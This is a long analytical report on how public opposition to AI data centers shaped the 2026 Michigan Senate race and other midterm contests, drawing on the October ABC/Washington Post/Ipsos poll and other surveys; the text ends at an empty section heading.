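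Unions were divided, as they were in Ohio. The Utility Workers Union of America endorsed McMorrow, and a local of the Iron Workers endorsed Stevens. Both unions belong to Michigan for Responsible Data Centers, a group that supports the industry. The United Auto Workers, which is not a member, endorsed El-Sayed.

McMorrow suspended her campaign on 5 July. Later that month Whitmer endorsed Stevens, joining Peters and several former senators and governors. Less than a week later, El-Sayed stood with residents in front of the Saline site, which Whitmer had championed, and argued that it was going ahead over their objections because of money (The Mining Gazette's *Senate primary heats up* (2026)). Keith quotes him as saying at a rally there that "we cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails."

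Data centers fit into his main argument about money in politics. Stevens had taken contributions from DTE's political action committee. Hoffman (2026), in *Executives Behind Controversial Saline Data Center Donated to Haley Stevens*, reported that two executives of Related Companies had given her campaign a total of $8,000. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $9 million the campaign had spent by late July, and it would not have bought much influence. The pro-Israel group AIPAC spent about $30 million on her behalf.

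El-Sayed won the primary on 4 August. A few days earlier, Cama (2026), in *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test*, had called it a crucial test of whether promising to crack down on data centers could help a candidate in a close statewide race. Other factors make it hard to tell how much the issue affected the result. El-Sayed and Stevens also disagreed about health care, immigration enforcement and Israel, and according to Bridge Michigan, no issue dominated the primary as much as campaign finance. The NRSC had also run ads promoting El-Sayed, and Stevens argued that Republicans wanted to face him because he would be easier to beat.

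In April, Emerson College polled 519 likely Michigan primary voters, and 55% opposed having data centers in or near their community, while 27% were in favor (Barn Raising Media). Opposition was much higher among Democrats.

The evidence that people would vote on the issue is mostly anecdotal. Amanda Robert of the Michigan Climate Action Network told Planet Detroit that many people on both sides had said they would abandon their party over data centers. Her group's webinar on the subject drew 600 people instead of the usual 100 or so. But people who sign up for a climate group's webinar are probably much more concerned about data centers than the average voter.

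### Rogers's call for a moratorium

Rogers had no opponent in the Republican primary and did not have to say much about data centers until August. In March, he welcomed a national framework for AI as a chance to "take it all to the next level". He endorsed Trump's version, which asked Congress to keep data centers from raising electricity costs and to speed up federal permits for them (Bridge Michigan). In a television interview in July, he said that rules should protect the grid and the environment, but that communities that wanted a data center should be able to have one and "ought to have direct benefit" from it.

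On 20 August, a reporter asked Rogers about his policy on data centers. "I think we need to take a pause, probably," he answered, "and make sure that we're answering all the questions that people have." He then told The Detroit News that he was calling for a one-year moratorium on new data centers in Michigan, until the state had a fair and transparent approval process that put local communities first. He said he did not support a federal ban.

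Axios had published the NRSC's memo about Ohio the day before, and the timing suggests a connection. But the message the NRSC had tested left the decision to local voters, while a statewide moratorium would overrule communities willing to accept data centers. Rogers had been closer to that message in July, when he wanted to let those communities decide.

Cama (2026), in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*, called this a "massive shift" that separated Rogers from most of his party. The change was large for Rogers, but he was not alone among Michigan Republicans. In early June, Jim Runestad, a state senator and chair of the Michigan Republican Party, had proposed a one-year halt to all data center projects, according to States Newsroom's *Runestad proposes one-year moratorium on data centers, urging caution and scrutiny* (2026). Another Republican, Jennifer Wortz,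 had led a bipartisan effort in the state House.

Rogers gave few details of what his moratorium would cover. The three House bills, as Planet Detroit describes them, are more specific. Until 1 April 2027, they would stop local governments and the state's environmental agency from issuing permits or other necessary approvals for data centers. They would also stop the Public Service Commission from approving agreements with data centers, such as DTE's contract for Saline. The Saline project already had its contract and was under construction, so a moratorium on new data centers would probably not have stopped it.

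A US senator could not have enacted any of this. The state legislature would have had to pass the bill and the governor would have had to sign it, and Whitmer had just chosen a voluntary pledge. The winner of the Senate race would take office in January 2027, only three months before the halt in the House bills was due to end. A senator could vote for a national moratorium, but Rogers opposed one. Voters could take his proposal as a sign of whose side he was on, but he was not promising to act on it in the Senate.

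The White House made Rogers's message harder to believe. On 31 August, 11 days after Rogers called for the moratorium, JD Vance came to Michigan to campaign for him and Trump posted that communities should "let Data Reign". Abdul for Senate's *JD Vance Comes To Michigan To Push Data Centers For Mike Rogers* (2026), a press release from El-Sayed's campaign, linked the visit to the post. It quoted Vance as saying that data centers were not "that controversial", but left out his condition that they return power to the grid. El-Sayed said Trump's post was "Mike Rogers' position on data centers". That was unfair to Rogers, who had publicly taken a different position. But Rogers had also promised to "stand with" the president, so voters had some reason to wonder whether he would keep disagreeing with Trump on the issue.

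### Two critics on the ballot

By September, both nominees were running as critics of data centers. The table compares what they had proposed by then.

| Subject | El-Sayed | Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers in Michigan | No more approvals until there are federal guardrails | One-year state moratorium |
| National moratorium | Had not endorsed one | Opposed |
| Electricity bills | Binding agreements to keep rates down, with penalties | Stronger guardrails against price increases |
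| Water | Cooling systems that recycle their water | Stronger guardrails to protect it |
| Local communities | Negotiated benefits, with the money in escrow | An approval process that puts them first |
| AI companies | Public ownership, and regulation like a utility's | Trump's national framework |

Under the position El-Sayed stated at Saline, Michigan would have approved no more data centers until Congress acted, which could have taken much longer than a year. This resembles the "conditional moratorium" that Amy Acton proposed in Ohio, but news reports usually described El-Sayed as not supporting a moratorium. He did not always take so strong a position. Elliott summarized his view in late August, saying that data centers should cover their power costs, limit their water use and give communities a "meaningful say".

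The nominees' main disagreement was about the AI industry. El-Sayed wanted to go further than Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock that would give the government a stake in them. This gave a clear choice to voters who cared about AI in general, but not to those who only wanted fewer data centers in Michigan. The choice would matter in the Senate because Congress has far more power over AI companies than over a township's zoning.

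El-Sayed therefore tried to show that Rogers could not be trusted on the issue. His campaign had no list of tax breaks like Husted's to use, so it focused on Rogers's finances. Citing The Lever, it said Rogers held between $1.7 million and $2.6 million in companies that stood to gain from friendlier technology policy and faster permits. He also had between $100,001 and $250,000 in a Blackstone real estate trust, and the campaign linked Blackstone to the Saline project. The Lever counted "nearly $150,000" in donations from people with AI and data center investments, which the campaign changed to "over $150,000" in its headline. Either figure is about 2% of the $7.6 million Rogers had raised by July.

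Rogers's investments are a fair reason to question his motives, but they are much weaker evidence than Husted's years of promoting data centers in office. They show that Rogers could profit from the boom, but not that he had done anything to bring it to Michigan. Curtis (2026), in *El-Sayed Hits Rogers for Profiting From AI*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, replied that El-Sayed's own mutual fund was benefiting from AI. Allnutt (2026), in *El-Sayed, Rogers face voter opposition to data centers in crucial Senate race*, confirmed that El-Sayed's holdings were limited to mutual funds. Curtis's comparison is weak too, because most broad stock funds own technology companies and their investors do not pick the stocks.

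Dan Cassino, a political scientist at Fairleigh Dickinson University, told Roll Call he thought candidates who had served in Congress would have an easier time with the attacks than those from state and local government, because they "weren't on zoning boards". He was talking about sitting members, but the point applies at least as well to Rogers, who left the House in January 2015, long before the AI building boom.

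El-Sayed had the advantage of consistency. He published his terms in January, when few candidates were talking about data centers, while Rogers changed his position 11 weeks before the election. Allnutt cites an August poll in which 62% of likely Michigan voters opposed data center development in the state, so El-Sayed's consistency could matter to many people. But many who blamed politicians for Saline would have had Whitmer in mind, and they could vote for either nominee without rewarding anyone who had approved it. El-Sayed's supporters therefore couldn't use the argument available to Brown's in Ohio, that voting against Husted would punish the man who brought the data centers.

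Data centers were only one of seven issues that Bridge Michigan used to define the race. Republican ads frequently attacked El-Sayed for wanting to abolish the federal immigration enforcement agency, and Trump and Rogers made an issue of his Muslim faith and Egyptian heritage.

### The 7th District

Voters in the 7th Congressional District, around Lansing, had a clearer choice. The Democrat, William Lawrence, co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a youth-led climate group. He made opposition to data centers central to his campaign and wanted a nationwide moratorium. Tom Barrett, the Republican incumbent, attacked "big tech billionaires" and had introduced a bill to preserve local control, but he did not propose stopping construction.

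Bills for a national halt already existed, so Lawrence was also promising something a member of Congress could vote for. The district includes Howell Township, which is on WKAR's list of local moratoriums. Barrett's approach would have let the township keep deciding for itself, while Lawrence's would have stopped construction even in neighboring towns that wanted a data center. Voters in the district who wanted a national halt could choose Lawrence for the House, but neither major-party nominee for the Senate had endorsed one.

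## The October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll

By October, the Senate nominees of both parties in Ohio and Michigan were promising to restrain data centers, and most Americans would have agreed with them. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll conducted from 9 to 13 October, 66% of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, 72% opposed building one in their own community, and 57% thought AI was bad for society. The poll is good evidence of national opinion three weeks before the election, but much weaker evidence of opinion in Ohio and Michigan. ABC's report on the results also has no figure for how much data centers mattered to anyone's vote.

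### The sample and the split questions

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults online through its KnowledgePanel, a standing group it recruits by random selection. The margin of error is 2 percentage points for the full sample and 2.2 for the 2,032 registered voters (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026)). Ipsos asked some questions of only half the respondents, in groups of 1,271 to 1,274 people, and the margin of error for those questions is 2.8 points.

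These margins already allow for weighting, which seems to have made little difference. For a half sample of 1,272 people, the simple formula gives 2.75 points, so weighting widened the margin by about 4% at most. Pollsters have to weight heavily when their respondents look unlike the population, and Ipsos apparently did not. (The respondents could still have been unusual in ways that weighting does not correct, such as their interest in politics.)

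Splitting a sample lets pollsters ask more questions without making the survey longer, and ask about two similar subjects without the first answer influencing the second. In one topline question, for example, Ipsos asked which party people "trust to do a better job handling" 13 issues, with "both equally" and "neither" as other possible answers. Everyone rated the parties on the economy and immigration. One half of the sample also rated them on crime, education, Iran, inflation, transgender issues, and Israel and Gaza. The other half rated them on the cost of living, corruption, healthcare, taxes and AI.

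Ipsos asked half the sample about inflation and the other half about the cost of living, which is nearly the same subject. Democrats led by 37% to 23% on inflation and by 38% to 24% on the cost of living. These similar results are weak evidence that the two halves were alike.

The figure for trust on AI therefore comes from about 1,270 people. ABC reported that several other questions also went to half samples but did not list them, so it is unclear whether its two data center questions went to the same people.

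### Opposition to new data centers

Nationally, 66% opposed the construction of new data centers and 30% supported it, which leaves about 4% who gave neither answer. The fullest account of the results is ABC's report as republished by the New Jersey radio station WOND (2026). It gives these figures for opposition to a new data center in the respondent's own community:

| Group | Opposed |
|---|---|
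| All adults | 72% |
| Democrats | 81% |
| Independents | 76% |
| Republicans | 58% |
| Under 30 | 80% |
| 65 or older | 69% |
| Rural | 78% |
| Suburban | 72% |
| Urban | 69% |

Opposition was 6 points higher for a local data center than for new ones in the country as a whole. To check whether chance could explain the gap, suppose Ipsos put the two questions to separate half samples of 1,272 people. The margin of error on the difference would be

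1.96 × √( 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,272 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,272 )

or about 3.6 points before weighting. If people really felt the same about both, a gap of 6 points would turn up about once in a thousand polls. Sampling alone is therefore an unlikely cause.

If the same people answered both questions, the evidence for a real gap is even stronger, because only people who answered the two differently contribute to it. For example, if all 2,545 people answered both, with 8% opposing only a local data center and 2% opposing only new ones nationwide, the margin of error on the 6-point gap would be about 1.2 points.

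The gap between local and national opposition to data centers is real but small. Assuming that nearly everyone who opposed data centers nationally also opposed one nearby, about nine in ten local opponents did not want them built elsewhere either. A lot of opposition to construction comes from people who want something built somewhere else, but that was not the main attitude here. In April, Change Research had found a wider gap of about 12 points.

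In October, most opponents would apparently have been content if no town accepted a data center. This matters because the administration, in its argument about China, treats local refusals as a coordination problem, with each town hoping that another will accept.

Support for new data centers was strongest among MAGA Republicans, those who identify with Trump's movement. They make up about six in ten Republicans, and 53% of them supported building more data centers nationally. That may not be a true majority, because the margin of error is almost 5 points if MAGA Republicans were a sixth of the sample, and almost 7 if only half the sample answered the question. But they were clearly more supportive than other people, of whom only about a quarter were in favor, assuming the same one-sixth share.

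Rural opposition was 9 points higher than urban opposition, probably more than chance would produce. ABC attributed the gap to city residents being much less likely to face construction nearby. That explanation fits the plans for new data centers better than it fits the existing ones. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis that found 87% of existing data centers in urban areas, while companies plan to build most of the new ones in rural areas. Many rural voters usually support Republicans, so the party had particular reason to worry about them. Still, 69% of city residents also objected, and the urban-rural gap was smaller than the gap between parties.

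These figures cover all adults, about a fifth of whom were not registered to vote. People under 30, the most opposed age group, also vote at the lowest rate. Including nonvoters probably makes little difference to the results. Even if 85% of unregistered adults had opposed a local data center, opposition among registered voters would still have been about 69%.

### AI and society

In the poll, 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Strong opinions were mostly negative, with 17% calling it "extremely" bad and only 2% "extremely" good. Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling it bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and older. Majorities of Democrats (63%) and independents (58%) also thought it was bad, while Republicans were more evenly split, with 51% calling it good and 47% bad.

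People were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, according to ABC News, with 50% saying it was good for them and 49% saying it was bad. So at least 8% of adults must have thought AI was bad for society but not for themselves. The true share is probably higher, because some people will have thought it was bad for themselves but not for society. Among Republicans, 57% thought AI was good for them, while 55% of Democrats thought it was bad for them. As with society, few people were enthusiastic, with only 3% calling AI extremely good for them and 15% calling it extremely bad.

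In the poll, 72% of adults opposed a data center in their community and 57% thought AI was bad for society, so at least 15% opposed a local data center without thinking AI was bad for society. Among Republicans, the minimum was 11%. These minimums don't account for sampling error, and the real figures are probably higher. A candidate who attacked data centers could therefore appeal to some voters who had no general complaint about AI.

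### The risks and benefits people expected

Ipsos also asked about specific risks and benefits of AI's growth. The table shows the share of respondents who saw a "high risk" of each harm or a "big chance" of each benefit, with results by party where ABC published them.

| Possible result | Answer counted | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | High risk | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
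| Many jobs disappear | High risk | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | High risk | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | High risk | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | High risk | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Everyday tasks become easier | Big chance | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| The US dominates AI technology | Big chance | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
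| People become more productive | Big chance | 20% | — | — | — |
| Many new jobs appear | Big chance | 13% | 9% | — | 17% |

About as many people saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction as saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that a high risk, while nobody would call a 5% chance of easier everyday tasks a big chance. The result shows that a third of adults took the danger seriously, but not that a third expected AI to cause extinction.

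The answers about work are easier to interpret because people were pessimistic about both job losses and job creation. In the poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 52%, including 42% of Republicans, saw little or no chance that it would create many new ones. On productivity, 38% saw little or no chance of improvement, nearly twice as many as saw a big chance.

Two of the benefits resemble the White House's main arguments for data centers. Only 30% of respondents, including 41% of Republicans, saw a big chance that the growth of AI would lead to American dominance of the technology. Some of the others may have thought that the United States would stay ahead anyway, or that dominance wasn't worth much. The 13% who expected many new jobs were asked about AI in general, so they may have had a different opinion of the construction jobs that Trump and the building unions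 talked about.

The risks ABC reported concern AI itself and do not include higher electricity bills, water use or the loss of farmland. ABC's account has no question asking opponents of data centers for their reasons, and the poll has no direct evidence that they were motivated by fears of hacking and unemployment. When Quinnipiac and Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in the spring, most of the common answers were about electricity, water and the surrounding area.

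### Regulation, Trump and the parties

Two-thirds of adults thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% thought it was doing about the right amount. Some 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans wanted it to do more, making this one of the few subjects on which most Republicans took the critical side. The poll came two weeks after Trump presented the companies' voluntary safety accord as an alternative to new rules.

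Only 30% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and about two-thirds disapproved. Among MAGA Republicans 80% approved, compared with 49% of other Republicans, which implies that about 68% of all Republicans approved. Among Democrats 92% disapproved, as did 75% of independents.

Among MAGA Republicans, 80% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 53% supported building more data centers. At least a quarter of them therefore approved of the president on AI without supporting one of his main AI policies. A Republican candidate who opposed data centers would be at odds with Trump's policy, but not necessarily with his most loyal supporters.

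Trump's 30% rating on AI is low, but people rated him poorly on nearly everything. His overall approval had reached a record low in results published three days before the AI results (ABC News' *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026)). In the April edition of the poll, 37% approved of how he was doing his job, 34% of his handling of the economy and 23% of his handling of the cost of living. His AI rating was within his usual range, so it doesn't show that his support for data centers hurt him.

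On AI, 26% trusted Democrats more and 19% trusted Republicans more. The question went to half the sample, and the margin of error on the 7-point lead is about 3.7 points, so Democrats were probably ahead. In April, ABC had found the parties about even. Democrats also gained on other issues between the two polls, so campaigning on AI may not explain the shift.

| Issue | April, Democrats–Republicans | October, Democrats–Republicans | Change in the Democratic margin | "Neither" in October |
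|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 31–30 | 37–23 | +13 | 33% |
| The economy | 33–34 | 37–28 | +10 | 29% |
| Cost of living | 33–28 | 38–24 | +9 | 34% |
| Reducing corruption | 26–26 | 32–23 | +9 | 41% |
| Crime | 25–39 | 30–35 | +9 | 25% |
| AI | About even | 26–19 | About +7 | 49% |
| Healthcare | 42–25 | 44–21 | +6 | 30% |

The April figures are from ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). On education, immigration and Iran, which the table leaves out, the Democratic margin grew by 6 to 9 points. The gain on AI was therefore about as large as the general movement toward Democrats would produce, and slightly smaller than the gain on most of the issues above. If attacking data centers had won Democrats special credit on AI, their gain there should have been larger than on other issues. The attacks may still have helped individual candidates such as Sherrod Brown without changing what people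 thought of the party.

Forty-nine percent of adults trusted neither party on AI, the highest share for any of the 13 issues. Navigator Research had earlier reported similar results, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 25% trusting Republicans more, and most of the rest trusting neither or unsure. Results depend on how pollsters ask the question. When the Rainey Center asked in May about data center construction, 38% chose each party, so about three-quarters chose one or the other. Ipsos offered "neither" as an answer, and people who distrust both parties often choose it when they can.

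### AP-NORC and the other autumn polls

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) released two sets of results on AI in the weeks before the ABC poll. It published the later set on 8 October, from a survey whose files it labels September 2026 (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In that survey, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

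The 64% and ABC's 57% come from different questions, so the gap between them does not mean that AI became more popular between September and October. Someone can believe that AI is good for society and still want it to slow down, as some leaders of AI companies did. Someone who thinks it is bad for society could also consider the current pace about right, though that must be less common.

The two surveys had similar results on the questions they shared. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with about two-thirds in the ABC poll. AP-NORC also found that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. On regulation, the closest comparison is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, in which 68% said there was "too little", almost the same as the two-thirds in the ABC poll.

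AP-NORC asked people how important various goals should be to the government. About 80% said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

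People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important, and the results do not show what they would give up. But competing with China came last in AP-NORC's list, and few people had put it first when the Rainey Center made them rank goals, so its low standing doesn't seem to depend on whether people rate the goals or rank them.

A survey AP-NORC conducted with the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute and published on 16 September found that the share of adults extremely or very concerned about the environmental effects of AI had risen from 41% to 53% in a year, with most of the increase among Democrats. Ramakrishnan and Sanders also found broader worries about how data centers affect the places around them. In the ABC poll, 58% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If environmental concern grew mainly among Democrats, something else probably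 explains much of the Republican opposition.

People can also be concerned about data centers without opposing them. Eriech Tapia, a Republican in Arlington, Virginia, told the AP that data centers provide valuable computing power that can help the country stay competitive, but that he was worried about their electricity use. He could have counted as concerned in one survey and as a supporter in another.

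Other polls asked about data centers more directly. In late August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that 51% considered new data centers bad for the country and 20% considered them good. ABC's negative figure in October was 66%, but many more people in YouGov's poll took neither side. Among people who took a side, 72% were negative in August and 69% in October. The polls also worded their questions differently, so these figures are consistent with little or no change in national opinion over the fall campaign.

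Opposition to a nearby data center ranged from nearly two-thirds in YouGov's poll to 75% in a mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes the Heatmap poll and another by Decision Desk, in which 69% were opposed. ABC's 72% is near the middle of these results. Excluding people who took no side, ABC's figure would be between 72% and about 75%, similar to the spring results from Gallup, Quinnipiac and Change Research, and lower than Annenberg's 81% in the summer. The difference from Annenberg's result does not mean opposition had fallen since July, because Annenberg offered a neutral answer. When nearly everyone has to choose a side, some people with weak opinions end up on each.

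ABC's report gives no earlier figures for its two data center questions, so the poll alone doesn't show whether opposition was growing. Heatmap, which asked more than once, found that the share who would strongly support a data center in their area fell from 13% to 4% in the year to August 2026.

The order of the questions, which ABC did not publish, might also have affected the October results. People who had just been asked about AI taking jobs or causing human extinction might have been more willing to oppose data centers. Change Research's April wording test was a milder version of this, and mentioning AI raised national opposition only from 51% to 55%, barely more than the margin of error. Even if the order of the questions added several points in October, most people would still have been opposed.

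### Ohio, Michigan and the vote

The poll is of almost no use for measuring opinion in any one state. Ohio has about 3.5% of the country's population and Michigan about 3%, so a national sample of 2,545 should include about 90 people from Ohio and 75 from Michigan. A figure based on 90 people has a margin of error of more than 10 points, and ABC published no results for individual states. The national results also may not reflect opinion in Ohio, where people had experiences that most Americans did not, including higher capacity charges and months of Brown's ads.

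State polls are better evidence of opinion in each state, even though their questions varied. The results in Ohio (71% for a temporary ban) and Michigan (62% opposed) roughly matched the national figures, so the ABC poll correctly indicated which side most voters in the two states were on.

It is harder to establish how those voters would act on their opinion. The first seven questions in the topline cover whether people planned to vote, how and for whom, which party they wanted to control Congress, how closely they were following the campaign, and which party they trusted on each issue. None covers how much AI or data centers mattered to their vote, and ABC reported no such question among its AI results. It also did not report how many people strongly opposed data centers, which would have been a rough substitute. Decision Desk found that 45% of its respondents would strongly oppose a data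 center near their neighborhood. Strong opponents are the most likely to change their vote, but many of them will care more about something else.

Only 31% of registered voters were following the midterms extremely or very closely, and 39% were not following them closely. To vote on data centers, people had to know where the candidates stood. In both Senate races, the candidates' positions had moved closer together in August. Some opponents of data centers probably couldn't have told the nominees apart on the issue, but they had plenty of other reasons to choose between them. At least half of adults in the same poll considered each category of household purchase it covered unaffordable.

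Knowing how opponents of data centers planned to vote would not help much either. Likely voters preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 52% to 44%, and Democrats were more opposed to data centers than Republicans were. Consider a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, half Democrats and half Republicans, who all vote for their own party whatever happens. At the rates in the ABC poll, 405 of the Democrats and 290 of the Republicans would oppose a data center in their community. Democratic candidates would therefore win 58% of the opponents and 31% of everyone else. A commentator could easily mistake that gap for a large effect of the issue, even though the issue changed no votes.

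In the poll, 58% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but the number willing to abandon their party over it could have been anywhere from very few to enough to decide a close race. Pollsters could get a better estimate by asking these Republicans whether they would vote for a Democrat over the issue, or by following the same voters through the campaign, as Annenberg did with opinion on data centers. Even then, people are not very good at predicting what will change their vote.

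## Did the White House misread the public?

Kyle Kondik, managing editor of Sabato's Crystal Ball, said the White House had misread the public on data centers. The October poll seems to bear this out, since two-thirds of adults opposed new data centers while the president was promoting them. But "misread" could mean several things. The White House may not have known that opinion had turned. It may have known and expected to change people's minds, or known and gone ahead anyway for the sake of the economy and the race with China. There is good evidence that officials knew by early 2026. They seem to have misjudged why people objected and what would win them over.

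### What the October poll can explain

Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), some of the first coverage of the poll, quoted the main results on the morning of 21 October without mentioning any election race. Eight days later, Nix (2026) wrote in *Ohio's Data-Center Revolt Is Upending the Midterms* that the pushback in conservative Ohio might help Democrats in the election.

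On 10 October, while Ipsos was still interviewing people for the poll, the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Will Voters Punish Politicians for Data Centers?* (2026), suggested that Ohio and Michigan might become "a test case" for whether voters would punish politicians over data centers.

The campaign against data centers was already months old when ABC published its poll, so the poll cannot have started it. Sherrod Brown's first ad on the subject came out in July, more than three months earlier. *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) dates to 18 August a National Republican Senatorial Committee memo that told AI companies data centers were "the new ingredient (and the new problem)" in Ohio. Later that month, The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026) reported that Republicans' public statements about data centers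 had turned sharply negative over the previous six months. ABC published its poll 13 days before the election, which left candidates little time to respond to it.

The poll can still describe the opinion that candidates were responding to if opinion was much the same in the summer, and it probably was. Gallup found 71% opposed to a local data center in March, and ABC found 72% in October.

A harder objection is that the ads may have produced the opposition ABC measured. By October, people in the contested states had been watching candidates attack data centers for months. But most of the change in opinion came before most of the ads. MPR News found that few ads mentioned data centers before the summer. In Politico's polls, support for a data center within three miles of the respondent's home fell from 37% in January to 24% by July, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%, according to *Boy,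 Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). The ads may have hardened people's opinions and influenced which politician they blamed, but they can't account for the 71% in March.

### When the White House knew

The White House had not misread the public when it published its AI plan in July 2025. In the most recent Change Research poll at the time, about twice as many voters supported a local data center as opposed one.

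The first warning came in the November 2025 elections. Fortune (2025) reported signs of a backlash against AI, with many voters objecting to the spread of data centers. The next month Trump signed an order seeking to limit state restrictions on AI, and told technology executives that the administration was "committed to total dominance in technology". He seems to have missed the warning, although the polls were still mixed. Even in January 2026, Politico had supporters nine points ahead of opponents.

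By then officials were already acting on complaints about electricity bills. They reached their agreement with the Mid-Atlantic governors in January, and the technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March. Tran (2026), writing in April, noted that the administration had also included its deal with the companies in the AI legislative framework it wanted Congress to adopt. These steps suggest that officials did not think the public was content. Axios wrote in August that the White House and the AI companies knew they had a serious political problem and had moved earlier in the year to address the biggest grievances.

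It is harder to tell whether Trump himself misread the public. About two months before the election, the columnist S.E. Cupp argued in *Trump on wrong side of AI issue* that candidates and both parties seemed "keenly aware" of how unpopular data centers were, but that Trump was not. Cupp cited his claim that communities without them would end up "backwards and poor". At a White House event on 19 August, he also warned that places refusing a data center would be "left behind" because "there are plenty of places that want it" (The Daily Beast). But on the same day he told reporters that data centers could use some help with public relations, which suggests he didn't think they were popular. He may have known that people objected but underestimated how many.

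Trump's political operation had similar polling a month before ABC's poll. On 14 September Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster and a central figure in his midterm campaign, sent Republican candidates a two-page memo, which Isenstadt (2026) describes in detail in *Scoop*. Fabrizio called unqualified support for more AI data centers "a losing position". In his polling, registered voters opposed building more of them without conditions by 65% to 24%. ABC's national figures were 66% to 30%. The two pollsters asked different questions of slightly different groups, but readers of Fabrizio's memo would have learned little about the level of opposition from ABC's poll.

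It is unclear whether Trump read Fabrizio's memo. On the day Fabrizio sent it, Trump said "it's all a hoax" and that data centers "make people wealthy". He may have thought the opposition was fake, or he may have known that people believed the complaints but thought them false.

JD Vance acknowledged the backlash, but his claim that nearly all of it was about electricity bills left out most of the reasons opponents had given Gallup.

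A poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, suggests that Trump was also wrong to treat opponents of data centers as people who did not want growth. The foundation asked about several kinds of development, and data centers were the only one with more opponents than supporters.

| Type of development | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| New housing | 58% | 15% |
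| Roads and highways | 48% | 18% |
| Solar farms | 47% | 22% |
| Wind farms | 43% | 22% |
| Data centers | 26% | 46% |

Solar farms also take up a lot of land, and roads bring noise and traffic. Respondents who accepted solar farms and roads but rejected data centers did not oppose construction in general. They may have thought a data center offered them less in return, or they may have disliked the companies and the technology.

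Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard a vaguer complaint from voters. He said they "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI, and that they felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). If Mamo was right, a promise about power bills would have addressed only part of the complaint, even if voters had believed it.

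### Whether people could be persuaded

Trump's comments on public relations suggest he expected to change public opinion. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them*, took him to mean that the public did not understand how "great" data centers were. In late September, Trump predicted they would become very popular.

This hope had some basis. Fabrizio found that 61% of registered voters would allow data centers with conditions and only 28% would prohibit them. If the 24% who supported construction without conditions would also accept it with them, then another 37% would accept data centers only with conditions. That is enough to turn a large majority against construction into a large majority for it. Many who told Ipsos they opposed new data centers may have been in this group.

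Fabrizio was testing a message for his own side, and questions that offer a reasonable-sounding compromise usually attract people who have not thought much about the subject. But the Echelon Insights poll from the summer had a similar result. Support for local bans fell once respondents heard about benefits for the community.

The difficulty was how to persuade voters. Fabrizio gave candidates a script and told them the order mattered. They were to first agree that voters were right to worry about utility bills, the power grid and water. They were then to refuse to support any project that made families subsidize it or let a technology company harm the surrounding community. They were to say only after that that a project could go ahead, if the company supplied its own power and protected ratepayers and local water.

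The conditions also had to be enforceable. Fabrizio wrote that a candidate who said this would stop being "a defender of technology companies" and become "the person imposing rules on them". He advised candidates never to say "I support building more data centers", because opponents would put the clip in an ad. He also advised against leading with jobs or China and against dismissing local concerns.

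Trump did most of the things on that list. He led with jobs and tax revenue, brought up China, and told towns that they would be poor. The White House's main answer on electricity was still a voluntary pledge. Opponents used Trump's words much as Fabrizio had feared they would use a candidate's. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 August that his remarks from the day before were already being used in a Nevada race in which Aaron Ford was the Democrat.

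Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster who had asked the White House for a more compassionate tone, compared the approach to telling the other person in a relationship "that they're wrong," and asked whether that had ever helped (Lumetta).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected to the very idea of a publicity campaign. She told Axios that the Republican committee's request for better messaging was "tone deaf", and that it was not the government's role to tell companies how to market their products. Hochul had just halted construction in New York and had a political interest in the argument. The committee's request was also less improper than she implied, since a party committee is not part of the government. Her criticism of the tone was stronger, because an advertisement from a company that wanted to use a family's water supply was unlikely to reassure a family worried about it.

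There is little sign that the persuasion worked before the election. Politico's figures moved 26 points against data centers between January and July, and ABC's October figures look much like those from the summer. The evidence best supports the view that the White House misread the public by overestimating how much praise for data centers would sway people. It seems to have done so while the president's own pollster was advising candidates to offer voters rules. But Trump gave no date for his prediction, and people might still come to like data centers if the money he promised them arrives.

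### Whether the White House accepted the cost

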